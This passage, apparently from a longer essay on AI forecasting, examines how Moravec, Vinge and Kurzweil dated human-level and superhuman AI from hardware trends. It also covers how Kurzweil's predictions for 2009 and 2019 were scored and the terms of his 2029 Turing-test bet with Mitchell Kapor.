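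Personal computers improved more slowly than Moravec had hoped. A later version of his calculation, quoted in *early retirement how soon*, equated the personal computers of 2008 with a brain weighing a tenth of a gram. On his scale that is about 7,000 MIPS, so computing power had doubled roughly every 22 months since 1997 rather than every 12. At that pace, a personal computer would match the human brain in the early 2030s.

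Moravec was about right if graphics cards count. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, has a rated speed of about 80 trillion arithmetic operations per second, close to his figure of 10¹⁴. But its thousands of small processors, working in parallel, reach this speed only on suitable problems. Moravec had met this difficulty himself in 1992, when he tried to run a robot program on a machine with 4,096 processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, and the computer on his desk already gave him 20.

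Human-level AI did not arrive with the first computers to match the brain's estimated computing power. Bostrom noted in 2005 that Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure, but that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI in recent years. He still saw no major one in 2008. This shows that a forecaster can be right about hardware parity without knowing when to expect human-level AI, though it does not refute Moravec, who had expected supercomputers to be doing other work.

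### From fast computers to intelligent ones

To get from hardware parity to a date for human-level AI, Moravec had to assume that ability follows soon after computing power. His main argument was that AI had disappointed people because its programs had lacked computing power. From 1960 to 1990 the power of computers in general grew a hundred-thousandfold, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, which he compared to an insect's brain. Researchers had gone from sharing machines that cost $10 million to having their own for $10,000, and the lower budgets cancelled out the progress in hardware. After 1990, the power available to them began to double every year. Soon programs recognised speech and robots drove long distances on roads.

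If Moravec was right, the failures of the 1960s and 1970s are weak evidence about forecasts made for faster machines, but the economist Robin Hanson was not convinced. He pointed out that Moravec's examples, such as chess, speech and handwriting, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought progress there depended on computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was programs' lack of knowledge, and faster computers might not help much with those.

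Hanson also asked whether, on Moravec's view, it would make sense to dismiss most AI researchers and spend their salaries on supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a simple model in which the hardware would be ready in year 20 with 1,000 researchers using ordinary workstations, or in year 14 with ten researchers and the same budget. But he did not believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, since they would have too few chances to try things and get lucky. This is a large concession, because if the discoveries could take longer than the hardware, a hardware date is only the earliest likely date for human-level AI, and Moravec had no comparable calculation for the discoveries.

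His own dates varied accordingly. In 1998 he expected cheap machines to have the necessary hardware before 2030, but humanlike competence to arrive in about 2038. During the exchange with his critics he wrote of working towards "AI around 2020". In a later article, *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with computers of 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. He used the same estimate of the brain's computing power each time, so the thirty-year spread comes from his other assumptions.

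### Steady work and insight

Hardware is much easier to forecast because it depends mostly on what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind", work that needs money and effort but no new insight. Publishers' release dates for video games, for example, are often too optimistic but seldom absurd, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. Moore's law, the regular doubling in the power of computer chips, is especially predictable because it averages the efforts of many engineers. Insight is harder to forecast, and mathematicians rarely predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis. They at least know exactly what they are trying to prove, whereas nobody knows which ideas AI is missing or how many.

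They therefore object to "Moore's law hence AI" forecasts, which treat the whole problem as grind without showing that no insight is needed. They name Bostrom's paper as an example. This is somewhat unfair, since he discussed the software at length and gave a separate date for it. But that date rested on a wild guess of fifteen years, and the precise hardware calculation did not make it more reliable.

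The best reply, which Moravec made in 1998, is that cheap computing can itself supply some of what seems to be missing. At 1 MIPS, he wrote, the best programs were crafted by hand. At 100 MIPS, programs had so many settings to adjust that learning from examples worked better. In the late 1980s, for instance, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for the parts of letters. By the late 1990s, the best ones learned everything from samples. He also expected manufacturers to train programs on large computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, and then copy the results into many cheaper machines. AI developers now work in much the same way.

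Learning methods improved with scale more than Bostrom expected. He wrote that backpropagation, the usual method for training artificial neural networks, worked for up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. Developers now use it to train language models with many billions of adjustable connections. The limits that seemed in 1998 to call for a better learning rule were largely due to a lack of computing power and data.

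Some of the progress still depended on new ideas. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, twelve years after Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure for the brain. Nobody could have predicted that date from the trend in computer prices. But part of the transformer's appeal was that many processors could train it at once, so even here it is hard to separate the effect of the new idea from that of the hardware.

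## 1993: Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence within thirty years

Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, were featured speakers at a NASA symposium on far-future technology in March 1993. Vinge relied on Moravec's estimates of computing power, but he forecast superhuman intelligence rather than a competent robot. He expected people to have the means to create it within thirty years, and the human era to end shortly afterwards.

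### When he made the forecast

Vinge presented the essay at the symposium, which took place on 30 and 31 March 1993. The catalogue entry for the proceedings, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), gives their publication date as 1 December. People sometimes date the forecast to 1992, but Vinge's list of his essays and talks, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, has nothing from that year. Its first entry is a 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity", and the next is the 1993 essay.

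The earlier date may come from an August 1992 workshop that Vinge describes in the essay. By November 1992, the symposium's call for papers, *Announcement and CFP* (Schilling, 1992), had listed him as a speaker but gave no title for his talk. Vinge thanked two colleagues for discussing a draft with him but did not say when he wrote it, so he may well have written part of the text in 1992. Counting from 1992 would only move the end of the thirty years from 2023 to 2022, and it would not affect the calendar years he also gave.

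### Three versions of the deadline

Vinge stated the forecast three times in the first two pages, and the versions do not match.

| Place in the essay | What he forecast | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | People will have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | None | March 2023 |
| Main text | The creation of greater-than-human intelligence "will occur" | None | March 2023 |
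| Next sentence but one, in brackets | He will be surprised if the creation falls outside these years | 2005 | End of 2030 |

The version in the abstract is the easiest to satisfy and the hardest to check. Vinge did not say whether "means" covers only the hardware or also the knowledge of how to program it. If someone created a superhuman program in 2028 that could run on a computer from 2022, the hardware would have existed in time but the knowledge would not. In the main text he forecast the creation itself, so that version failed when March 2023 passed without any superhuman intelligence. The version in brackets allows almost eight more years.

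Vinge added the calendar years in response to a complaint from Charles Platt. The complaint was fair, since Simon's twenty-year forecast and Good's first dates were all about thirty years old by then. Fixed years stop the date from moving, but they don't address Platt's more worrying point that people with similar beliefs had already been wrong.

The versions are consistent if thirty years was a round figure for when Vinge thought the event likely and 2030 was an outer limit. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that he would be more comfortable watching these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty", which suggests that he sometimes had a date near 2013 in mind.

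Vinge's word "surprised" could reasonably imply a range of probabilities. If he meant that he had given an outcome less than a 10% chance, he put more than 90% on the years 2005 to 2030, and a miss would give him a Brier score above 0.81. If he meant less than a 25% chance, he put more than 75% on those years, and a miss would give him a score above 0.56.

It is also unclear whether Vinge meant to cover the possibility that the event never happens. Strictly, an event that never happens does not happen after 2030, so the sentence could assume the event happens and be only about when. Vinge did allow that "maybe it won't happen at all". But he had just written that he believed superhuman intelligence would be created within thirty years, so the natural reading is that he would be wrong if 2030 ended without it.

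### Four routes and one trend

Vinge based the forecast largely on the growth of computing power, for which he cited Moravec's *Mind Children*. He saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Researchers might build a superhuman computer. A large computer network and its users might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. People might become so closely connected to their computers that they counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

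Having four routes made Vinge more confident that one would succeed. This reasoning holds only to the extent that the routes can fail separately. Suppose each has a 30% chance of success by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is still 30%. Vinge wrote that the first three depended in large part on better hardware, and he later added that biology did too, indirectly. A halt in hardware progress would therefore have set back all four. Other obstacles are less widely shared. For example, a biologist who wants to improve memory does not need to know how to program it.

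Vinge thought that improving people was probably a much easier route than pure AI, because it could build on an existing mind without anyone first working out what a mind is. He called this intelligence amplification and proposed, among other things, that chess tournaments admit teams of people and computers. He also wrote that the Internet "may run us into the Singularity before anything else", though he left this out of the version he published in the *Whole Earth Review* that winter. So far, pure AI has advanced much further than the other routes. Even in chess, programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little.

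The wider choice of routes also makes the forecast harder to judge. Vinge believed that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. If such a team counted as superhuman, the forecast had already come true when he made it. He clearly meant something stronger, and in 2010 he described the target as creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". This is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine, except that the creature need not be a machine.

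### Software after hardware

Vinge expected software to be the last part of the AI route to arrive. He thought it was probably foolish to hope for human-level AI on hardware weaker than a brain. Such hardware could in principle suffice if people accepted a very slow machine, but he considered this far-fetched. He thought writing the software would more likely involve many false starts and require computers to experiment on, so the first self-aware machines would arrive only when hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

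Vinge did not estimate how long the experiments would take. At the symposium's panel discussion, the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked how an intelligent being could design an algorithm more intelligent than itself. Vinge replied that the word "design" might have to mean less than it usually does. Programmers would set their tools to generate partial solutions, keep whatever worked and do more of it. They would not fully understand the result, but he noted that parents do not fully understand their children either. The transcript is in NASA's *Vision-21* (1993).

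This was a good answer, and it broadly describes how developers now train language models. But a method of searching for a program does not show how long the search will take, so Vinge's date still depended on the hardware.

Other speakers on the panel seemed to expect slower timetables. Carol Stoker, a NASA planetary scientist, spoke of fifty years when she asked whether people wanted to build machines that would put them out of business. Myron Krueger, who worked on virtual reality, said that many people thought technology was moving rapidly but he found it "amazingly slow".

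### The workshop of August 1992

Vinge's evidence about hardware parity included the opinions of specialists at a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", which the supercomputer manufacturer Thinking Machines Corporation held from 24 to 26 August 1992. Vinge reported that the participants had little sympathy for arguments against machine intelligence, such as those of the mathematician Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle. They generally agreed that a mind does not need a biological brain, but disagreed about how much computing a brain does.

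One minority thought the brain was at most 1,000 times as powerful as the largest computers of 1992. If computing power doubled every 18 months, computers would close that gap within fifteen years, by 2007. Most participants accepted Moravec's range for parity, 2002 to 2032. Another minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people generally believed. If so, the brain might be as much as ten billion times as powerful as those computers. Closing that gap at the same rate would take about fifty years, until about 2042.

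These groups disagreed by much more than Moravec and his critics did later, when Sandberg's estimate was a hundred times Moravec's. Vinge did not report how many people were in each group, and people who thought the project hopeless probably did not attend. The workshop is reasonable evidence that Moravec's estimate was respectable among people who hoped to build thinking machines, but much weaker evidence of what computer scientists in general thought.

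Vinge's range also fits the majority's estimate less well than it seems to. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030, but the majority's estimate allowed for hardware parity as late as 2032, and he expected self-aware machines to need hardware well beyond parity. Someone who accepted both points should not have been very surprised by a date in the 2030s or 2040s. Vinge may have expected parity early in the range, in which case he was right about supercomputers, or he may have expected one of the other routes to succeed first. He did not explain how he got from the workshop's dates to his own.

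### The signs he told people to watch for

Vinge expected some signs of the Singularity to appear in advance. The most important was that automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, until the old predictions of "true technological unemployment" came true. In the symposium version he wrote that people were already seeing this, but in the *Whole Earth Review* version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he changed this to a prediction that they would.

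The change was wise. Unemployment in the United States was 7.0% in March 1993 and 3.5% in March 2023, when the thirty years ended. Software had taken over a great deal of skilled work, from preparing tax returns to laying out circuits, but people had moved to other jobs. Language models have since begun to do much more programming, writing and translation. The automation of higher-level work has clearly arrived, but mass unemployment had not followed by 2023.

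His other signs are weaker. He expected ideas to spread faster, and thought that new ideas now took about eighteen months to enter the wider culture, where they had once taken decades. This was his own impression, and he joked that he might be losing his imagination with age. He also expected other artists to share the difficulties of science-fiction writers, who could no longer imagine a far future without superhuman minds. Comic-book writers had told him they worried about how to impress readers once ordinary technology could show any image. Computer graphics and image generators have justified that worry, but neither requires anything close to human-level AI.

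Vinge also thought that critics of machine intelligence would have "good press" for some time, so their popularity could not count as evidence against his forecast. He warned that the arrival of superhuman intelligence would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers, who might be adjusting a few settings on a model that had never shown any sign of intelligence. If that is right, a lack of signs in 2029 would be only weak evidence against an arrival in 2030.

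Vinge was more specific about what would happen if his forecast failed. If neurons were as powerful as a minority suspected, or if Penrose or Searle was right, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s. He reasoned that each generation of chips is more complex than the last, so engineers have to automate more of the design work. If machines could not take on enough of that work, progress would stop, and people would have very powerful computers but "nothing would ever 'wake up'".

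Part of this did happen. In about 2005, the clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped rising at their earlier rate. But manufacturers put several processors on each chip and connected more chips together, so total computing power kept growing. The fastest supercomputer in June 1993, the Thinking Machines CM-5, performed about 60 billion operations per second. In 2022 the American machine Frontier performed 1.1 × 10¹⁸, about 18 million times as many. The top speed doubled about once a year until 2013, then closer to once every two years until 2022, so growth slowed about a decade later than in Vinge's scenario but did not stop.

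Hardware progress did not halt, which favors Vinge's forecast but is only weak evidence about how powerful a neuron is. Engineers kept improving chips for thirty years with design software that was nowhere near human-level AI, so the link he proposed between the brain's power and hardware progress was evidently much looser than he thought.

### His reviews of the forecast

In 2003, Vinge added notes to the essay that appear in a later reprint, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). He still considered the range of 2005 to 2030 reasonable, but he thought the 1993 text had missed the strongest argument against the Singularity, which was that people might get the hardware and never learn to organise it. In that case, software projects would keep growing until nobody could manage them.

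He expressed this as a half-serious law that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows in proportion to the *logarithm* of its hardware's power. If hardware power doubles every two years, it becomes about a million times as great over forty years, but the software improves by only twenty equal steps, one for each doubling. Under such a law, a hardware trend would be a very poor guide to the date of superhuman intelligence.

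Vinge recommended watching two trends, the progress of large software projects and the use of ideas from biology in massively parallel systems. The second turned out to be more informative, because artificial neural networks are loosely based on the brain and run on thousands of processors at once. Developers trained these networks instead of specifying every step, which partly avoided the problem of software complexity.

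Vinge's 2003 notes also made the event harder to date. He distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. In a later essay, which Gizmodo quotes, he argued that a hard takeoff was possible partly because malicious programs can spread quickly through computer networks. A hard takeoff would have an obvious date, but after a soft one people could argue for years about whether the event had happened by 2030. A soft takeoff would also contradict the 1993 abstract, in which the human era ends "shortly after" the means exist.

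His confidence is easier to judge from his later talks. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), he called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing" but the most likely outcome that was not a catastrophe. Two years later he gave a talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" Someone who gave 40% to the Singularity, 30% to catastrophe and 30% to everything else could have made the 2005 statement. If Vinge held similar odds, he was much less sure than the "will occur" of 1993 suggests, although he may have become more cautious in the meantime.

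In July 2010 Vinge spoke at a conference on applications of AI, and his notes for the talk are titled *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010). Friends had been asking him whether the Singularity was on schedule. He answered that it was still the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, with the dates he had given in 1993. Supercomputers had passed 10¹⁵ operations per second, which he thought kept hardware progress in line with Moravec's projection. He added vast networks of tiny sensors and processors to his list of possible routes, and no longer listed biology separately.

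His evidence about AI was weaker. He wrote that perhaps the starkest sign of progress was how computer models and Bayesian statistics had taken over the sciences. These are valuable tools, but a statistical method applied to one problem at a time shows very little about general intelligence. He was more convincing when he told the audience to watch self-driving cars and machine translation over the next few years, and said that any problems left unsolved would themselves be revealing.

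Unlike Good and Moravec, Vinge did not change his dates between 1993 and 2010, and little had happened by then to justify a change. Suppose that in 1993 he gave 5% to the years before 2005, 90% spread evenly over 2005 to 2030, and 5% to a later date or never. By July 2010 most of his range still lay ahead, so the chance of "later or never" should have risen only to about 7%. By the end of 2023 the same calculation gives 17%. When Vinge died in March 2024, his forecast of 2005 to 2030 still had more than six years to run.

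## 1990 to 2024: Kurzweil's forecasts and how they were marked

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Ray Kurzweil repeated his long-standing forecasts that a computer would pass the Turing test in 2029 and that the Singularity would arrive in 2045. Unlike Vinge, he had also made well over a hundred forecasts for earlier years, so people could check his method long before 2029.

### The dates in four books

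By Kurzweil's own later account, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) described machines greatly exceeding human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century, which allows any year up to 2050. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) was more precise, giving 2029 as the date when a machine would pass the Turing test. According to its jacket, computers would exceed the brain's memory and computing power by 2020, "with human attributes not far behind".

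*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted that supercomputers would have enough power to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and that machines the size of a personal computer would by about 2020. Effective software models of human intelligence would follow by the mid-2020s, and a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. The book also introduced 2045 as Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

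The two main dates have not moved since, though the timing of one earlier step is less firm. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview for the management writer Tom Peters's website, Kurzweil expected software models of all the brain's regions by the late 2020s, which leaves very little time before the test. The meaning of 2045 has also changed somewhat. In 2005, he described the Singularity as a period of technological change so rapid that it would transform human life irreversibly, but in 2024 he described it as an event in which people merge with AI and multiply their brains' computing power millions of times.

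### "Within several decades"

Kurzweil's vaguest forecast is in the first chapter of the 2005 book. He writes that "within several decades" information technology will cover everything people know and can do, and "ultimately" also the brain's ability to recognise patterns and solve problems, along with its emotional and moral intelligence.

This forecast covers at least as much as human-level AI, since it includes moral intelligence, which few definitions of human-level AI mention. But it sets no specific deadline, and the word "ultimately" could mean that the hardest abilities come later than the rest. Kurzweil's date for the Turing test, 2029, is 24 years after 2005, and his date for the Singularity, 2045, is 40 years after. "Several decades" usually means at least three, so the phrase fits 2045 better than 2029.

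Kurzweil was probably not counting so carefully. Later in the same chapter he describes a computer that passes the test as having "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". If he meant this literally, most of what he promised within several decades would exist by 2029. The sentence is best read as an introduction to his argument, and the predictions with fixed dates as the forecasts that can be proved wrong.

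### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil derives his dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design, so progress is exponential. Moore's law is only one stage of this trend. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he traced the growth back to the machines that processed the 1890 American census and counted four technologies before the integrated circuit. He expects a new technology to take over whenever an old one reaches its limits.

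Kurzweil uses the human genome as an example of how people misjudge exponential trends. In 1990, scientists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, so finishing in fifteen years seemed impossible. But output that doubles every year grows ten-thousandfold in just over thirteen years, and the project did finish on time.

Kurzweil's second, much bolder claim is that the rate of growth itself increases, because cheaper technology attracts more money. He estimates that the overall pace of innovation doubles every decade, so 25 years would bring as much progress as a century at the rate of the early 2000s. His figure matches a sum that counts every year at the pace reached at the end of its decade: (10 × 2) + (10 × 4) + (5 × 8) = 100. If the pace rises smoothly instead, the same progress takes about thirty years.

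It is also unclear what this pace measures. Kurzweil plots important events in biological and technological history and finds that the gaps between them shrink steadily. He combines fifteen lists of such events to show that the pattern does not depend on his choices. But everyone who compiles such a list today knows recent events better than ancient ones, and combining the lists does not remove a bias they share. The price of computing is much better evidence because anybody can measure it.

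### Working out 2045

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying its 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each. The result is 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, the "20 million billion" he gives in Edge's *The Singularity*. This is 200 times Moravec's figure but below the top of Bostrom's range. In his 2005 book, he used a rounder 10¹⁶.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he got from there to 2045:

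1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. One year's new computers will therefore perform at least 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. This equals the power of all human brains together, or ten billion people at 10¹⁶ each.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A year's new computers will then be a billion times as powerful as all human brains.

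Kurzweil places the Singularity at the last step because he thinks the third step would not expand human intelligence enough. AI Impacts objects that he gives no reason why exceeding human intelligence a billionfold should matter when matching it does not.

The growth rate is a bigger problem. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings, and Kurzweil allows roughly fourteen years, or less than six months per doubling. In 2005 he wrote that the power of information technology was doubling about every year. In his 2024 book, he says the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every sixteen months, and reports that it had grown about 11,200-fold since 2005. Doubling every year would have multiplied it by more than 200,000.

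| Time for computing per dollar to double | Time for thirty doublings | Date reached from the early 2030s |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 months | 14 years | Mid-2040s |
| 12 months | 30 years | Early 2060s |
| 16 months | 40 years | Early 2070s |

The trend in computer prices leads to a Singularity in 2045 only if it speeds up a great deal, and by Kurzweil's own figures it has not begun to. He still wrote in 2024 that the Singularity was on schedule. He could defend the date by lowering the threshold to a thousandfold excess, which needs only ten doublings, or about thirteen years at the current rate. But if the threshold can change that easily, the calculation does little to support any particular year.

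His forecast for personal computers was also too early. The 1999 book described a machine costing about $6,000 in today's money that would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2019. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a sceptic's blog post, compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion. Graphics cards are a fairer comparison. Four of the Nvidia cards that went on sale in 2022 cost about $6,400 and are rated at about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ together, roughly a sixtieth of his figure. At sixteen months per doubling, buyers would reach it in about 2030, eleven years late. (The same cards are several times faster at the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use, so the exact delay depends on what counts as a calculation.)

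### The allowance for software

Kurzweil agreed that fast hardware was not enough. He expected the software to come from studying the brain. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and that researchers already had working models of about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He predicted that they would understand all the regions within two decades.

Kurzweil also argued that imitating the brain would not require copying every detail. A single insulin-producing cell in the pancreas is very complicated, but a model of how the whole organ regulates insulin is much simpler. Similarly, a program might reproduce what a brain region does without simulating each of its connections. This is a sensible reply to the objection that the brain is too complex to imitate.

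Kurzweil's argument from brain scanning does not give a date. Better scans yield more data, but nobody knows how much data it takes to discover how a brain region works. AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil never measured software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress, so his argument does not show that both would be ready at the same time.

Developers have instead made today's language models by training large neural networks on text, which didn't require a detailed model of the brain's regions. The mid-2020s forecast was therefore poor for neuroscience, though not necessarily for AI.

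### An economist's objection

The Australian economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book when it appeared, and republished the review with a new introduction as *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). Exponential progress in one industry does not automatically spread to the rest of life, and Quiggin complained that technology outside computing had slowed to a crawl. His copy of the book took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as a steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's time, and Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier.

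The new introduction frames the problem in terms of the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the elasticity for computing is exactly 1, people buy twice as much when the price halves, and their spending stays the same. If it is 1.1, spending rises by about 7% with each halving and is eight times as large after thirty halvings. If it is 0.9, spending falls to an eighth over the same period. Quiggin thinks the true value has been close to 1 for decades, because information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant. If that continues, computers can become a billion times cheaper without dominating the economy.

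Quiggin reports that enthusiasts usually reply that slow cars won't matter once people can upload their minds or assemble goods from atoms. This assumes most of what they are trying to prove. Kurzweil's own argument contains a better answer. He expected cheaper computing to attract more money and yearly spending to rise tenfold by 2030, so in effect he assumed an elasticity above 1.

Quiggin accepts that superintelligent agents, if they are ever built, would make AI grow fast enough to take over the economy. In late 2026 he found it slightly more plausible that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged, though he added that no one can be sure. His objection matters much more for Kurzweil's 2045 forecast than for his 2029 one, because a computer could pass a test of typed conversation even if the economy had hardly changed.

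### The marks for 2009

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019 and 2029 in detail. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong. Kurzweil answered that he had made 108, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. Counting both groups as correct gives a score of 94%. Later in 2010 he published a full review, in which he counted 147 predictions and judged 127 correct, or 86%.

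To get an outside opinion, Stuart Armstrong, who also studied the Dartmouth and Dreyfus forecasts, divided the same material into 172 predictions in *Assessing Kurzweil* and asked volunteers to mark each as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine people marked predictions for him directly, and one of them marked all 172. A separate group took part through Youtopia, a volunteering website. In 2020 he organised a similar exercise with 105 predictions for 2019. Of the 46 people who signed up, 34 returned their marks, and 24 of those completed the whole list. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

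| Who marked | Year judged | Predictions | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | | 6% |
| Kurzweil, full review | 2009 | 147 | 86% | | 14% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

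(Kurzweil's "true" column includes the predictions he called essentially correct, and the remainder includes those he called partially correct.)

For 2019, the volunteers judged 52% of the predictions simply false and only 12% simply true. They agreed unanimously on five, which they all judged false and which were all about virtual reality or communication at a distance. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images convincing enough to make people think the caller was in the room. The prediction with the best mark was that a human underclass would still exist. The second-best mark went to a more impressive prediction, that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption but privacy would remain a major political issue because databases recorded almost everything they did.

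### Why the scores differ

Kurzweil and the volunteers compared the predictions with the same events, so most of the gap must come from how they read the predictions. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie gives several examples of loose wording. Kurzweil had predicted that displays built into eyeglasses would project images into people's eyes. He counted this as correct because such displays existed, and said he had never claimed they would be common. He had also written that translation software would be "commonly used" for telephone calls between speakers of different languages, and defended this by citing smartphone apps that appeared at the end of 2009.

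Kurzweil had also predicted that in 2009 people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He defended this by arguing that a processor with several cores contains several computers, though few readers in 1999 would have understood the prediction that way.

Scores also depend heavily on whether markers give partial credit. Kurzweil correctly expected most people to use portable computers in many shapes and sizes by 2009, but in the same sentence he predicted computers in rings and earrings. A generous marker calls the prediction weakly true, and a strict one calls it false. One critic who required every part of a prediction to be basically right gave Kurzweil a score of only 10 to 20%.

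The number of predictions depends on how the marker divides Kurzweil's claims, as the three totals for 2009 show. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list treats these as two predictions, so Kurzweil gets the first wrong and the second right, even though the second means almost nothing without the first. Splitting claims can also lower the score. If four predictions all depend on a technology that never arrived, a marker who lists them separately records four misses instead of one. Because predictions can depend on each other in this way, 105 of them provide much less evidence than 105 independent tests would.

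The volunteers had weaknesses too. They were mostly readers of LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI, and some may not have known about new products. Nobody gave them another forecaster's predictions to mark for comparison. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, but there is no obvious way to calculate the odds of guessing that China would become a powerful economic player. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. The second judgement is safer because it needs no baseline, and both groups of volunteers gave Kurzweil less than half the score he gave himself.

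### Wrong or early

Kurzweil's defenders say that he is usually right about what will happen but off by a few years on when. Some of his predictions support this claim. Machine translation of conversation and glasses that caption speech were not in ordinary use in 2009, but both became practical within about a decade. Other predictions look like plain mistakes. He expected carbon nanotubes to be a common material for computer circuits by 2019, but manufacturers still use silicon.

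Many of the forecasts were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. At a conference in 2003, the biologist James Watson predicted that within fifty years there would be drugs that let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that they would be available in five to ten years. No such drug existed by 2013. Doctors now prescribe very effective drugs for obesity, but these work mainly by reducing appetite. Kurzweil's forecast could be marked as early because effective drugs did arrive later, or as wrong because people who take them lose weight mainly by eating less.

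Kurzweil's forecasts could be early by a fixed number of years or by a constant factor. If everything happens ten years later than he expected, his 1999 predictions for 2019 should be mostly true in 2029, and a computer should pass the Turing test in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he expected, those dates become 2039 and 2059. Marking the 105 predictions again in 2029 and 2039 would help show which is right, though his score will probably rise either way, because most of the predictions stay true once they become true.

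Some predictions that miss their dates will come true later for unrelated reasons. Kurzweil predicted that most meetings and lessons would take place remotely in 2019. They did not, but many suddenly did in 2020 because of the pandemic. Predicting something too early is a serious fault in someone who claims to forecast dates. Kurzweil himself has said that he began studying technological trends because inventions often fail because of bad timing.

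### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

The forecast for 2029 is much less open to interpretation, because Kurzweil agreed in advance how to judge it. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet him that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stakes are $20,000 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*), which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

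*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. A committee of three runs the test: Kurzweil or his nominee, Kapor or his nominee, and a third member whose position is between theirs. The committee chooses three judges and three human contestants whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the three people by text for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The judges then say whether each of the four is human or a machine, and rank them from least to most human.

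Kurzweil wins if, before the end of 2029, at least two of the three judges take a computer for a human and its median rank equals or exceeds that of at least two of the three people.

The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a computer is indistinguishable from a person, so that each judge ranks the four at random and calls only the lowest one a machine. The computer then passes a trial 56% of the time. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. With three trials, it would pass at least one 92% of the time, a majority 59% of the time, and all three 18% of the time. The committee has to write the detailed procedures, and its decision on this point could settle the bet.

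Short chat tests cannot settle the bet. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test by fooling a third of the judges in five-minute conversations. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil was unimpressed and published a transcript of his own conversation with the program. He did not claim victory, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. A program can get through five minutes by joking and changing the subject, and posing as a child excuses a lot of ignorance. In two hours, a judge can teach the program something new, ask about it an hour later and check whether the answers are consistent. Language models have since done far better than Goostman in short tests, but nobody has won the bet.

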